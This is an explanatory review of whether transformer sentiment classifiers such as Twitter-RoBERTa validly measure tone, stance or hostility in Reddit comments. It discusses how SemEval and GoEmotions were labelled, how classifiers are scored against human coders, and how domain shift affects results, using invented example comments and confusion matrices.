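# Validity of Transformer Sentiment Models on Reddit and Similar Discussion Text

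## How sentiment classifiers work and how they are used on Reddit

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text by the tone it expresses, usually with a sentiment classifier, a model that labels each text negative, neutral or positive. Researchers run these classifiers on collections of online comments too large for anyone to read, then report summary figures, such as the share of comments labeled negative or the average tone each month. Many of those comments come from Reddit, a site where people discuss news, politics, illnesses, hobbies and other topics in long threads of replies.

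A common choice for this work is Twitter-RoBERTa, a family of models trained on tweets and developed by Cardiff NLP, the language-processing group at Cardiff University. Researchers download a trained model, apply it to Reddit comments, and treat its labels as measurements of what people there feel or think. The last step is doubtful, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the model processes a comment.

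### One comment through the model

Take an invented comment, posted in a city's Reddit community under a link to the new bus schedule: "Who approved this timetable? It's unreadable."

The sample code in Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis*, the documentation page for the first version of the model, replaces user names with "@user" and links with "http". It only replaces names that start with @, so Reddit user names written with u/ are left unchanged. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, but a rarer word like "unreadable" may be split into "un" and "readable". The vocabulary includes single bytes, so the tokenizer can also handle misspellings and emoji. The model accepts at most 512 tokens, and the software usually cuts off the rest.

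Each token enters the encoder, the main body of the model, as a list of 768 numbers. Each of the encoder's twelve layers recalculates every token's numbers using a weighted mix of information from the other tokens on both sides. The word "approved" is fairly positive by itself, but by the last layer its numbers also depend on the "Who" before it and the "unreadable" after it. This use of context is the main advantage of such a model over counting good and bad words.

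A final layer turns the encoder's output into three raw scores, one per label. Call them *z*. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_{neg}} + e^{z_{neu}} + e^{z_{pos}}}$$

Suppose the timetable comment gets raw scores of 1.2 for negative, 0.9 for neutral and −1.0 for positive. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46 and 0.37, with a sum of 6.15, so the softmax values are 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06. The classifier labels the comment negative because that class has the highest value, and it would give the same label if the value were 0.99 instead of 0.54.

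The 0.54 is the weight the model gives the negative label relative to the other two. It does not measure how negative the text is, so a mild but clear complaint may well score higher than a furious one phrased as a joke.

### Where the scores come from

The model's weights are set in two rounds of training. In the first, called pretraining, the model receives text with some of the words hidden and adjusts its weights to predict them. This text needs no labels, so the model can be trained on very large amounts of it. RoBERTa, the general English model on which the classifier is built, was pretrained on 160 gigabytes. *TWEETEVAL* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on tweets and, for comparison, trained another model on tweets alone. The model with continued pretraining had the best average score over seven tweet-classification tasks. On sentiment,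 it scored slightly higher than ordinary RoBERTa, 72.9 against 72.0 out of 100.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, Barbieri and colleagues added the layer that produces the three scores and trained the whole model on 45,389 tweets that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. For each tweet, training compares the model's scores with the human label and adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, to make that label more probable. The model learns how words go together during pretraining, but it learns what counts as "negative" only from the labelled tweets.

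Two versions of Cardiff NLP's Twitter sentiment model are in common use. Cardiff NLP says the first, *twitter-roberta-base-sentiment*, was pretrained on about 58 million tweets, though the paper gives 60 million, collected between May 2018 and August 2019. The second, which adds "latest" to the name, was pretrained on about 124 million tweets from January 2018 to December 2021, so it is no longer current. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, built its language model because vocabulary changes. A model trained before the pandemic, for example, would miss much of what "lockdown" came to mean. Their measure of how badly a model predicts hidden words in new tweets rose by almost 10% after a year. On the sentiment test, the newer model scored 73.7, less than a point better than the old one. It has more recent vocabulary, but both versions learned what counts as negative from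 the same benchmark collection.

### Threads, and how researchers turn them into numbers

Unlike a tweet in the training data, a Reddit comment almost never stands alone. Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, where a discussion starts when someone posts a submission, which has a title and sometimes a link or text. Other people comment on the submission or on one another's comments, forming a tree. In *Social Contagion in COVID-19 Discussions Within the Belgian Reddit Community*, Van Wesemael, Rocha and colleagues (2026) call the post or comment that a comment answers its parent. A comment's ancestors are its parent, the parent's parent and so on up to the submission. If somebody replies "Same" to the timetable complaint, the complaint is the parent, and the bus schedule is one step further up. In the r/Belgium data, comments outnumber submissions by about 62 to 1, based on the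 counts in the study's preprint (Van Wesemael, Rocha and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers usually collect the threads that match some keywords or subreddits, then run the classifier on each comment separately, without the rest of the thread. A reply such as "Same" is therefore classified without the comment it answers. The researchers then convert the labels to numbers and average them by month, community or group.

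Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used the first version of Twitter-RoBERTa in this way on about 2.7 million Reddit comments about the Israel-Gaza war, and plotted the average polarity of each side's comments by month. *'A Little Bubble of Friends'* (2025), a study of LGBTQ+ people's experience of the pandemic, applied a Cardiff model to comments from five subreddits and compared the communities. Three LGBTQ+ annotators first labelled 1,000 of the comments, and the team fine-tuned the model again on 800 of them before using it, a precaution that the ready-made pipeline does not include.

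Researchers normally code negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. *Topic and Sentiment Trends in Semaglutide Discussions on X* (2025) uses this coding to compute an average for each user, and Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, use it to compute daily averages on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents. With this coding, the average is the positive share minus the negative share. A forum with 40% negative, 40% neutral and 20% positive comments therefore has the same average, −0.2, as one with 20% negative, 80% neutral and no positive comments, even though the first has twice the share of negative comments.

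Other researchers keep more of the model's output. Van Wesemael and colleagues subtract the negative score from the positive one, which gives the timetable comment −0.48 instead of the −1 it gets under the standard coding. *TWEET INSIGHTS* (Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) describes Cardiff NLP's own trend tool, which averages the softmax scores instead of using the labels. These methods change the size of the numbers but don't give the model any more of the thread as input.

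VADER, an older kind of tool, is still widely used on Reddit. It scores text with a word list and a set of rules rather than a trained language model. Each word in the list has a positive or negative value, and the rules adjust these values for features such as negation and emphasis. VADER then adds up the values and rescales the sum to a compound score between −1 and +1. *A Multi-Level Data-driven Framework for Understanding Perceptions Towards Cycling Infrastructure Across Regions* (2026) averages these scores over Reddit posts and comments by city, country and subreddit. Researchers can also turn scores into labels by setting cutoffs near the middle of the scale. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek*, a study of Reddit discussion about the Chinese AI company, treats scores between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral. VADER is attractive because it needs no labelled data and very little computing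 power, and anyone can look up why a comment got its score. However, a comment that contains no listed words scores 0, whatever it means.

### What the label measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept the researcher wants to measure. A sentiment label may therefore be valid for one concept and not for another. In the documentation for the newer model, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), the example sentence "Covid cases are increasing fast!" gets the label negative with a score of 0.72. That seems a fair measure of how gloomy the discussion is, but it does not measure what the writer thinks of masks or how the writer treats other people.

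Researchers often want to measure stance or hostility rather than sentiment. Stance is whether an author is for or against a named target, whatever the tone of the text. Oded separates it from sentiment because a comment with a negative tone can side with either party to a war. In Oded's results, average polarity was negative in both camps and differed between them by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Hostility is different from both sentiment and stance, and means attack, contempt, condescension or dismissal aimed at a person or group. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which scored chatbot answers about brands with a multilingual relative of Twitter-RoBERTa, notes that a negative value shows only that the negative class scored highest, not that the answer was hostile or said something negative about the brand.

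Even a writer's own mood may be out of reach. Van Wesemael and colleagues found that comments resembled their parents in sentiment more than random pairing would produce, and their model of the exchanges suggests that people adapt their tone to the post they are answering. They conclude that expressed sentiment may be a poor guide to the underlying kind. (The same classifier scored both parent and reply, so shared subject matter could account for part of the resemblance.)

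Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which means that repeated measurements give the same result, or that two coders working separately agree. A saved copy of Twitter-RoBERTa is about as reliable as an instrument can be because it gives the same comment the same scores every time, but it would do so even if the labels were meaningless.

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a model reproduces the human labels in a standard test set, in this case a set of tweets. A high score is evidence that the model learned how those labellers classified the tweets, but it doesn't show that they had the researcher's concept in mind. The model may also perform worse on other text. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a group of sentiment models with an average reported F1 of 0.74 scored 0.41 on labelled Reddit comments.

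### Scoring a model against human coders

F1 and related metrics are all calculated from one table, called a confusion matrix. Suppose coders label 200 comments and agree on a gold label for each, which is the human label used to score a model. The model then labels the same comments. For each gold label, the confusion matrix counts how often the model gave each label. The counts here are invented.

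| Gold label | Model: negative | Model: neutral | Model: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 45 | 13 | 2 | 60 |
| Neutral | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Positive | 5 | 7 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a label that are correct. The model labeled 80 comments negative and was right about 45, so its precision for that class is 0.56. Recall is the share of comments with a given gold label that the model labels correctly. For the negative class, that is 45 of 60, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. It is 0.64 for the negative class, 0.67 for neutral and 0.70 for positive. Macro F1 is the plain average of these class scores, 0.67, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

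Cardiff's models score 72.9 and 73.7 on tweets in macro-averaged recall, the unweighted average of recall for negative, neutral and positive tweets. Neither score shows what share of the negative tweets the model finds, or how many other tweets it wrongly labels negative.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Model and coders agree on 133 of the 200 comments, an accuracy of 0.665. But two labellers who handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree 36% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

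$$\kappa = \frac{0.665 - 0.36}{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.48$$

Ben Chaabane and colleagues tested two sentiment models on 300 hand-checked Moltbook records. Twitter-RoBERTa performed well, with an accuracy of 0.84, a kappa of 0.76 and a macro F1 of 0.84, while the multilingual version scored 0.62, 0.43 and 0.62. These accuracy and kappa values imply a chance agreement of about a third, which is what a sample split evenly among the labels would give. The forum as a whole appears far from evenly split, since Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 80% of all its posts neutral. Precision depends on the mix of classes, so it can be quite different in the full collection.

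An average score can also hide poor performance on one class. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compares a RoBERTa classifier with human coding of 279 app reviews and finds F1 scores of 0.81 for the negative class, 0.83 for positive and 0.54 for neutral.

Published claims tend to be less nuanced. *Delay, deny, and defend*, a study of Reddit comments about American health insurers, reports that 75.41% of 59,644 comments expressed negative sentiment and interprets this as a sign of significant public anger. Its classifier had only two labels, positive and negative, so even questions and neutral statements of fact had to receive one of them. About 42% of the positive comments fell in a topic of casual remarks such as "LOL" and "Thank you".

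A third label would help, but it would not be enough to make the percentages reliable. In the invented table, the model labels 40% of the comments negative, while the coders label 30% negative. Both label 20% positive, but only because the model's errors cancel out, with 12 of its 40 positive labels wrong and 12 other positive comments missed. The statement "40% of comments were negative" is true only if three conditions hold. The people who labelled the training tweets must have meant by "negative" what readers will take it to mean. The model must apply that meaning to replies it receives without their parent comments or posts. Its errors must also cancel out, be small enough, or be known well enough for someone to correct the total.

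## What the training labels record

A classifier learns what counts as "negative" from labelled examples, so the result depends on which texts the annotators labelled and what question they were asked. The model also learns from careless labels and from labels the annotators disagreed on.

The two datasets that matter most for research on Reddit are SemEval-2017 Task 4 and GoEmotions. Twitter-RoBERTa's three labels come from SemEval-2017 Task 4, a collection of tweets. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments, so it seems like the obvious way to avoid applying a model trained on tweets to Reddit.

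### How the SemEval organisers chose their tweets

SemEval is a series of workshops where research teams compete on shared language-processing problems, and its Twitter sentiment task was in its fifth year in 2017. For the 2017 test set, described in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019) picked topics trending on Twitter, including Donald Trump, Aleppo, the iPhone and vegetarianism, and downloaded tweets that mentioned them. They then removed near-duplicates and kept the topics that still had at least 100 tweets. For English training data, they pooled the tweets from all earlier editions.

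Those earlier tweets also mention popular people, products and events, but they went through one more filter. Because neutral tweets greatly outnumbered the rest, Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2013 Task 2*, removed every tweet that had no word with a clear positive or negative score in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of word sentiment. Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2019) did the same in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, and both papers acknowledge that the filter biases the data to some degree. A neutral tweet from those years therefore contains at least one word that looks emotional in some sense, and the annotators never saw flat statements without such a word. The annotators of the 2017 test set also never saw replies like "Same", which name no topic.

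### From five votes to one label

In 2017, at least five crowd workers labelled each tweet. Each worker rated the tweet overall and its attitude to the topic, both on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Twitter-RoBERTa was trained on the overall ratings, reduced to three classes.

The instructions, which the organisers carried over from 2016, asked how positive or negative the message was in general. They came with examples but did not define either word. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, object to this common way of asking, because it leaves each annotator to decide what counts. One of their problem cases is the rhetorical question, which one person may read as a plain query and another as a sign of frustration. ("Who approved this timetable?" is a text of that kind.)

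For their own tweets, Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators what kind of language the speaker was using, and listed criticism, judgement and doubts about someone's competence as negative. Only 6.5% of their training tweets fell in the class between positive and negative, compared with 45% of the SemEval-2017 training data. Much of the difference must come from the tweets themselves, which were collected through hashtags about abortion, feminism and other disputed subjects, but the wording of the instructions probably contributed.

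The SemEval organisers then combined the five annotators' votes into one label. If three of the five chose the same point on the scale, that point became the label. Otherwise the organisers converted the votes to numbers, from −2 for strongly negative to +2 for strongly positive, and rounded the average to a whole number. Averages tend to fall near 0, so the organisers moved the rounding cutoffs from ±0.5 and ±1.5 to ±0.4 and ±1.4. With five votes, the average is always a multiple of 0.2, so the change matters only if an average of exactly 0.4 counts as positive. The invented examples below assume that it does.

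| Tweet | Votes | Sum | Average | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +1, 0, 0, −1 | 2 | 0.4 | Positive |
| B | +2, +1, −1, −1, −2 | −1 | −0.2 | Neutral |

Tweet A barely counts as positive, and under ordinary rounding it would be neutral. Tweet B might read "Love the new timetable, I needed the exercise." Two annotators take it at face value and three see a complaint, but those three disagree about how strong the complaint is. No point on the scale gets three votes, so the label comes from the average score. That label is neutral, although three of the five annotators called the tweet negative and none called it neutral.

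Before 2016, the same tweet would have been labelled negative. In 2013, for example, annotators could label a message positive, negative, neutral or objective, and the organisers merged the last two. They used the majority label and discarded tweets without one, which according to Nakov and colleagues were about half of the total. About 60% of the 2017 training data dates from 2016 and includes tweets without a majority label, while the rest comes from years when the organisers had removed them.

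Contested tweets are common, too. In the 2016 test set, which later became training data, all five annotators agreed on 2,760 of 20,632 tweets and a majority agreed on another 9,944. The organisers labelled the remaining 7,928 (38%) by averaging the annotations. Ordinary fine-tuning gives these averaged labels the same weight as unanimous ones.

The finished dataset has these class counts:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total |
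|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 19,902 (40%) | 22,591 (45%) | 7,840 (16%) | 50,333 |
| Test | 2,375 (19%) | 5,937 (48%) | 3,972 (32%) | 12,284 |

The training set has about 2.5 positive tweets for every negative one, while the test set has 1.7 negative tweets for every positive one. The test tweets date from December 2016 and January 2017 and concern different topics, which may explain the difference. Either way, the share of negative texts depended on what the organisers collected, and the model was trained on relatively few negative examples.

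### GoEmotions and the Reddit it leaves out

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled using 27 emotion categories plus Neutral. Researchers can group the emotions into positive, negative and ambiguous to get something like a sentiment label. The comments date from 2005 to January 2019 and come from English-language subreddits with at least 10,000 comments.

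The team wanted enough examples of each emotion, and they did not want the model to learn the worst behavior on Reddit. Their rules serve both aims well, but each rule makes the data less like an ordinary thread.

| Rule | What it removes from ordinary Reddit |
|---|---|
| Keep comments of 3 to 30 tokens, counting punctuation | Very short replies, and longer arguments, stories and advice |
| Drop not-safe-for-work subreddits with many offensive or vulgar comments, and drop any other comment with an offensive or adult word | The crudest communities, and much of the open abuse elsewhere |
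| Read comments that mention identity and drop those offensive to a group | Prejudice that a word list would miss |
| Drop subreddits with more than 30% neutral comments, or less than 20% positive, negative or ambiguous ones | Places where people mainly exchange facts, such as help forums, and places with one prevailing mood |
| Thin out the commonest emotions and the largest subreddits | The natural proportions of both |
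| Show raters the comment alone | The parent comment, the subreddit and the author |

The team used a preliminary classifier trained on 2,200 labelled comments to decide which subreddits were too neutral. An early model's predictions therefore helped determine which comments later models would learn from. A subreddit could fail the limit on neutral comments even if 65% of its comments were emotional.

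Three raters labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They were to mark the emotions that the writer expressed, but only where they felt reasonably confident, and to choose Neutral if they were not certain of any. Neutral therefore covers both comments that seemed to have no emotion and comments that raters were unsure about, and it makes up 26% of all labels. Raters often could not tell what emotion a reply expressed if it made sense only next to its parent comment.

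At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31%. Most comments had three raters, so full agreement was unusual. This is not very surprising, since raters chose from 28 categories, some as similar as annoyance and anger.

### Disputed labels

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked its own workers to check 1,000 random GoEmotions comments, and they found strong errors in 308. The Next Web (2022) reported the audit that July. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding fault with other people's labels, but some of the labels it cites are hard to defend, such as a negative emotion label on an exultant "let's go" in capitals.

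Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023), in *Context Unlocks Emotions*, attribute more of the labeling problem to missing context. One comment in the dataset, "Noooo not the booze", is labeled Neutral. That label is fair if a friend has just offered the writer a choice between alcohol and soda, but sadness or disappointment fits better if somebody has just dropped the bottles at a party. They find the problem worst in comments of only a few words. On their account, a second team reading only the comment would often replace one guess with another, so Surge AI's 31% includes both outright mistakes and comments that have no single right answer.

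There is also some evidence that correcting labels would not help much. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained classifiers on GoEmotions and two other emotion datasets. Revising suspect training labels with help from a language model produced no consistent improvement across three training runs. This result doesn't show how many GoEmotions labels are wrong.

Their main experiment concerns a problem that would remain even if annotators made no mistakes. They gave one RoBERTa model a separate output layer for each of the three datasets and ran all three on the same texts. On 2,765 social-media posts, the layer trained on the BRIGHTER dataset flagged 70.8% as fearful, while the layer trained on GoEmotions flagged 7.6%.

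The two ranked the posts in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, so they differed mostly in how much fear a text had to express before they labeled it as fear. Across all the comparisons, the share of training texts that carried a given label explained about half of such gaps. The results for surprise were worse, because two of the layers differed on which texts expressed it at all, and they gave opposite results when Öhman and Koufakou compared how much surprise two collections of tweets showed.

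Those results are about emotions, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for sentiment. But the label "negative" is no less vulnerable to the same problem than the label "fear". A model trained on tweets of which 16% were negative may well flag fewer comments as negative than one trained on data with a larger negative share, even if both rank the same comments as most negative.

### Tone, feeling, stance and hostility

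Suppose a researcher wants to know how the new bus timetable went down on the city's subreddit. That could mean the tone of the comments, the authors' feelings, their stance towards the timetable or their hostility to one another. The following invented comments come apart on these points:

| Comment | Tone | Author's feeling | Stance on the timetable | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finally. I was sick of freezing at that stop." | Mostly negative | Probably relief | For | None |
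| "Reading is hard, sweetie. You'll get there." | Mildly positive | Contempt or amusement | For, by implication | Condescension towards the person who complained |
| "They've cut the 11 p.m. bus." | Neutral | Unknown | Probably against | None |

The overall SemEval label comes closest to tone. The organisers trained annotators to distinguish tone from an opinion about a particular subject. One example they gave annotators is a football fan's tweet that begins "Saturday without Leeds United is like Sunday dinner" and complains that the day doesn't feel normal. Rosenthal and colleagues give it as weakly negative overall and highly positive towards Leeds United. Using the overall label to measure support for the club would count this fan as unsupportive.

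In another of their examples, a tweet that says refugees are facing difficulties is weakly negative overall but neutral towards refugees. Annotators were to mark an opinion about the topic only if the tweet expressed one, not because it reported bad news. Twitter-RoBERTa learned from the overall labels, so it was not trained to judge opinions about a topic.

The author's feeling is harder to determine, because anyone else who labels the text has to guess. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social-media posts and label the emotions in them using the GoEmotions categories. Other people then labelled the same posts. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached a macro F1 of 0.32 against the author's own labels, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Language models from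 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better at 0.40, which is still poor.

Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, found much the same on Vent, a social network whose users tag each message with their own emotion. They showed readers 2,640 of these messages, and the average reader picked the writer's broad emotion category, out of nine, 34% of the time.

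A model trained on the writers' tags scored 0.40 against what the writers had reported and 0.47 against what readers perceived, though it was not trained on readers' labels. A text apparently carries more information about how readers will perceive it than about how its author felt. The Vent model mostly confused negative emotions with other negative ones. Positive, neutral and negative are much coarser categories, so a three-way label should do better than these figures suggest, though it still records a reader's impression.

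### How far stance and sentiment come apart

The evidence on stance is better because researchers have had people label the same tweets for both stance and sentiment. Mohammad and colleagues did so first, with more than 4,000 tweets about five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. At least eight people judged whether each tweet's author was for or against the target. Some months later, at least five people judged the sentiment of each tweet's language without seeing the target.

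Mohammad and colleagues had both sentiment and stance labels, so they could test how well a perfect sentiment classifier would detect stance. They converted the human sentiment labels into stance labels, reading positive as "for" and negative as "against" for each target, or the reverse if that scored better. Being able to pick the better-scoring mapping gave them more help than a researcher would normally have.

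The score averaged the F1 values of the "for" and "against" labels, on a scale of 0 to 100. Across the five targets, predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored 53.1 on average. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40.1, so sentiment carries some information about stance. But a simple classifier that learned stance directly from short sequences of words and letters scored 58.0.

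The scores behind the average varied widely by topic. On atheism, predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored 65.8, about as well as the simple stance classifier. On climate change it scored 34.3, worse than the 42.1 for assuming that everyone was concerned. A good match between tone and stance on one topic therefore doesn't justify using sentiment to infer stance on another.

People often show their stance on one target by talking about another. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is praise for Bush, but a reader can infer that its author opposes Donald Trump. Among the tweets against a target, about 27% expressed an opinion about someone or something else. Annotators could usually infer the stance from that opinion, but they needed to know the target, which a sentiment classifier never receives.

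Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, found that 56% of the supportive tweets in Mohammad and colleagues' data had negative sentiment. People defend a cause by attacking whatever threatens it, as in a tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat.

Aldayel and Magdy then collected 6,324 replies about antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ topics. They showed annotators the parent tweet as well, which makes this the closest of these datasets to a Reddit thread. The result hardly changed, with 54% of the supportive replies labelled negative. In the LGBTQ replies, 30% had negative sentiment but only 7% opposed the target. Treating negative sentiment as opposition would have given more than four times the actual amount of opposition. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not have helped, because human annotators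 assigned these sentiment labels.

A text can also take a side without any sentiment, as the survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) points out. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes this as the normal state of political posting: even openly activist sources come out mostly neutral in sentiment totals, since much of what they publish is reports of events and organisational news. A neutral label on such a post tells the researcher nothing about its author's side. (Genuinely neutral stances are rare. Annotators saw one in fewer than 1% of Mohammad and colleagues' tweets.)

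The survey calls sentiment and stance orthogonal, meaning that neither predicts the other. This overstates their independence for a subject like atheism, where the two clearly overlap, and probably for product reviews. Most of the evidence comes from controversies, where both sides have many reasons to be angry. But many Reddit studies are about controversies, and Oded's set of comments on the Israel-Gaza war is consistent with the survey's claim, since polarity was nearly equal on both sides.

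There is much less evidence on hostility, mainly because neither SemEval nor GoEmotions had annotators label it. An insult will often be labeled negative, but so will grief, bad news and a complaint about the weather. People can also express contempt without negative words. Mohammad and colleagues note that people who ridicule somebody may be enjoying themselves, and they had to give ridicule its own answer option so that annotators would know where to put it, but then merged it with negative language.

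The GoEmotions labels for anger, annoyance and disapproval describe the writer's emotion but not whom it is aimed at, though they sound closer to what a researcher of hostility needs. Yang and colleagues include the comment "Calm down bro" in their list of doubtful labels. The dataset labels it Neutral, but they think it could equally express annoyance, anger or care. As a reply to someone who was upset, it could be dismissive or kind, and the raters couldn't see the parent comment to judge which. The labels also don't cover the plainest cases of hostility well, because Demszky and colleagues removed comments with offensive words before the raters started.

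## What changes when a model trained on tweets reads Reddit

Even if the SemEval labels captured exactly what a researcher wanted, they would still be labels for tweets. Many researchers assume this hardly matters. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* applies the newer Twitter-RoBERTa to Telegram messages without further training, on the grounds that both kinds of text are informal and that sentiment is too general a task for a custom model to add much.

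Whether that is right depends on domain shift, which is any difference between the texts and labels a model learned from and those in the collection a researcher wants to study.

### Three ways the data can differ

Let x stand for a text and y for its gold label. P(x) is how common each text is in a collection, and P(y|x) is the probability that human coders would give text x the label y. Together they determine P(y), the share of each class:

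$$P(y) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning on tweets gives the model an estimate of P(y|x) for tweets. On Reddit, all three quantities can change.

P(x) changes when people write differently. *Investigating Semantic Differences in User-Generated Content by Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis Means* (Ploscă, Curiac and Curiac, 2024) contrasts the traditional 280-character limit on tweets with Reddit's room for long posts and detailed debate. *Model Hubs and Beyond* reports that the longest text in the TweetEval sentiment data has 88 words. A Reddit user may write 200 words attacking a new bus timetable and then conclude that the old one was worse. Coders could probably agree on a label for that comment, but the training data contain nothing that long.

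A model trained on tweets has trouble with texts that contain both praise and complaint, even short ones. Sharma and Sirts (2024), in *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, ran a Twitter-RoBERTa model on about 560,000 Reddit posts. In the 3.6% of posts with both positive and negative emotion words, the model's labels split almost evenly among negative, neutral and positive.

P(y) changes when a forum has a different mix of classes. Technical forums are a clear example, because people there mostly ask and answer questions. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ten labelled datasets of software developers' writing. In the three datasets from the question site Stack Overflow, 42%, 69% and 79% of the texts were neutral, compared with 45% in the SemEval training data.

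A different mix of negative, neutral and positive comments changes how far a researcher can trust a label. In the invented confusion matrix for 200 comments, the model labels 75% of negative comments, 30% of neutral ones and 12.5% of positive ones as negative, and its precision for the negative class is 0.56. If the model made errors at the same rates in a technical subreddit where 10% of comments are negative, 80% neutral and 10% positive, it would label about 327 of every 1,000 comments as negative. Of these, 75 would be negative, 240 neutral and about 12 positive. Precision would fall to 0.23 solely because the mix had changed.

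The best label for an ambiguous comment can change too. If texts within each class look the same in both places, and the model's scores are accurate probabilities for tweets, Bayes' rule gives the corrected score:

$$P_{new}(y \mid x) \propto P_{old}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{new}(y)}{P_{old}(y)}$$

The timetable comment had scores of 0.54 for negative, 0.40 for neutral and 0.06 for positive. Adjusting these from the SemEval training mix to the technical subreddit's mix gives about 0.32, 0.66 and 0.01, so the comment should be labelled neutral. Both conditions are strict, and texts within a class rarely look the same on two platforms, but the calculation shows why two labels with close scores on Twitter may have clearly different scores elsewhere.

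P(y|x) can also change because the same words mean different things on Reddit and Twitter. On r/changemyview, a debating subreddit, users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, so "Have a delta" is a friendly concession. In a tweet from 2021, "delta" might well refer to the coronavirus variant. In-jokes are even harder to classify. If bus 14 is notorious for not turning up, regulars on the city's subreddit may write "Blessed by the 14 again" after waiting an hour. A reader from elsewhere would call that positive, and the model very likely would too.

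Training on more tweets would not fix this kind of error, because the information is not in the text. The model would need labels from people who know the forum. P(y|x) also changes if the forum's annotators follow different instructions from SemEval's, even if every word keeps its meaning.

### Long comments and new words

RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens, including a marker at each end, exists because the model has a separate set of learned numbers for each position in a text and none for positions past the limit. Researchers therefore have to shorten longer texts. *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026), for example, cuts YouTube comments at 512 tokens before running the newer Twitter-RoBERTa on them. Ploscă and colleagues set a lower limit of 128 tokens for their own RoBERTa models after finding that most of their comments had fewer than 200, so some comments may have lost their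 endings.

In English text, 512 tokens is under 400 words, and most Reddit comments are far shorter. The posts in Sharma and Sirts's data averaged 28 words, although they had removed any over 200. Truncation therefore matters little for a typical thread, but it can matter a lot for submissions that tell a story or for subreddits where people argue at length, because the writer's verdict often comes at the end, which the software cuts off. Splitting the text and averaging the scores keeps every word, but the average may not reflect the tone of the whole text. A researcher can at least count and report how many texts exceed the limit.

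Word meanings also change over time. In *TWEET INSIGHTS*, Loureiro and colleagues track these changes by building a numerical representation of each word from each month's tweets and measuring its distance from the word's representation for 2018 and 2019. "Parasite" moved away from its usual associations in January 2020, shortly before the film *Parasite* won four Oscars, and its share of positive tweets rose. Within months it was associated with disease again. "Folklore" shifted when Taylor Swift announced an album of that name in July 2020, and it stayed close to music after the excitement passed. A burst of attention doesn't always cause a problem, though. "Macron" became much more frequent during the 2022 French election without changing its meaning.

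The sentiment figures for "parasite" come from the group's own classifier, so they can't show whether it handled the new meaning correctly. The standard benchmark can't show this either, because its test tweets are older than either Twitter-RoBERTa model's pretraining data. A score of 73.7 on those tweets doesn't measure how well a model handles words that appeared later.

### Newer tweets

ChatGPT provides a better test because it came out in November 2022, eleven months after the last tweets used to pretrain the newer model. In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023) started with tweets posted between December 2022 and June 2023 with the hashtag #ChatGPT. They removed duplicates, advertisements and the most active accounts, which left 314,645 tweets, and labelled a random 1,000 by hand. They tested three classifiers without retraining them: VADER, Twitter-RoBERTa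 and XLM-T, a similar model pretrained on tweets in eight languages. The scores are macro recall, as on SemEval.

| Classifier | Hashtags left in | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| XLM-T | 67.1 | 67.6 |

Random guessing scored 32.8. Twitter-RoBERTa thus lost about 11 points compared with SemEval without leaving Twitter. It got 3.5 of them back when Koonchanok and colleagues deleted strings of hashtags and removed the # sign from the rest, which is a lot for a change in formatting. (They chose the best setting on the same 1,000 tweets, so 65.9 is probably a little flattering.)

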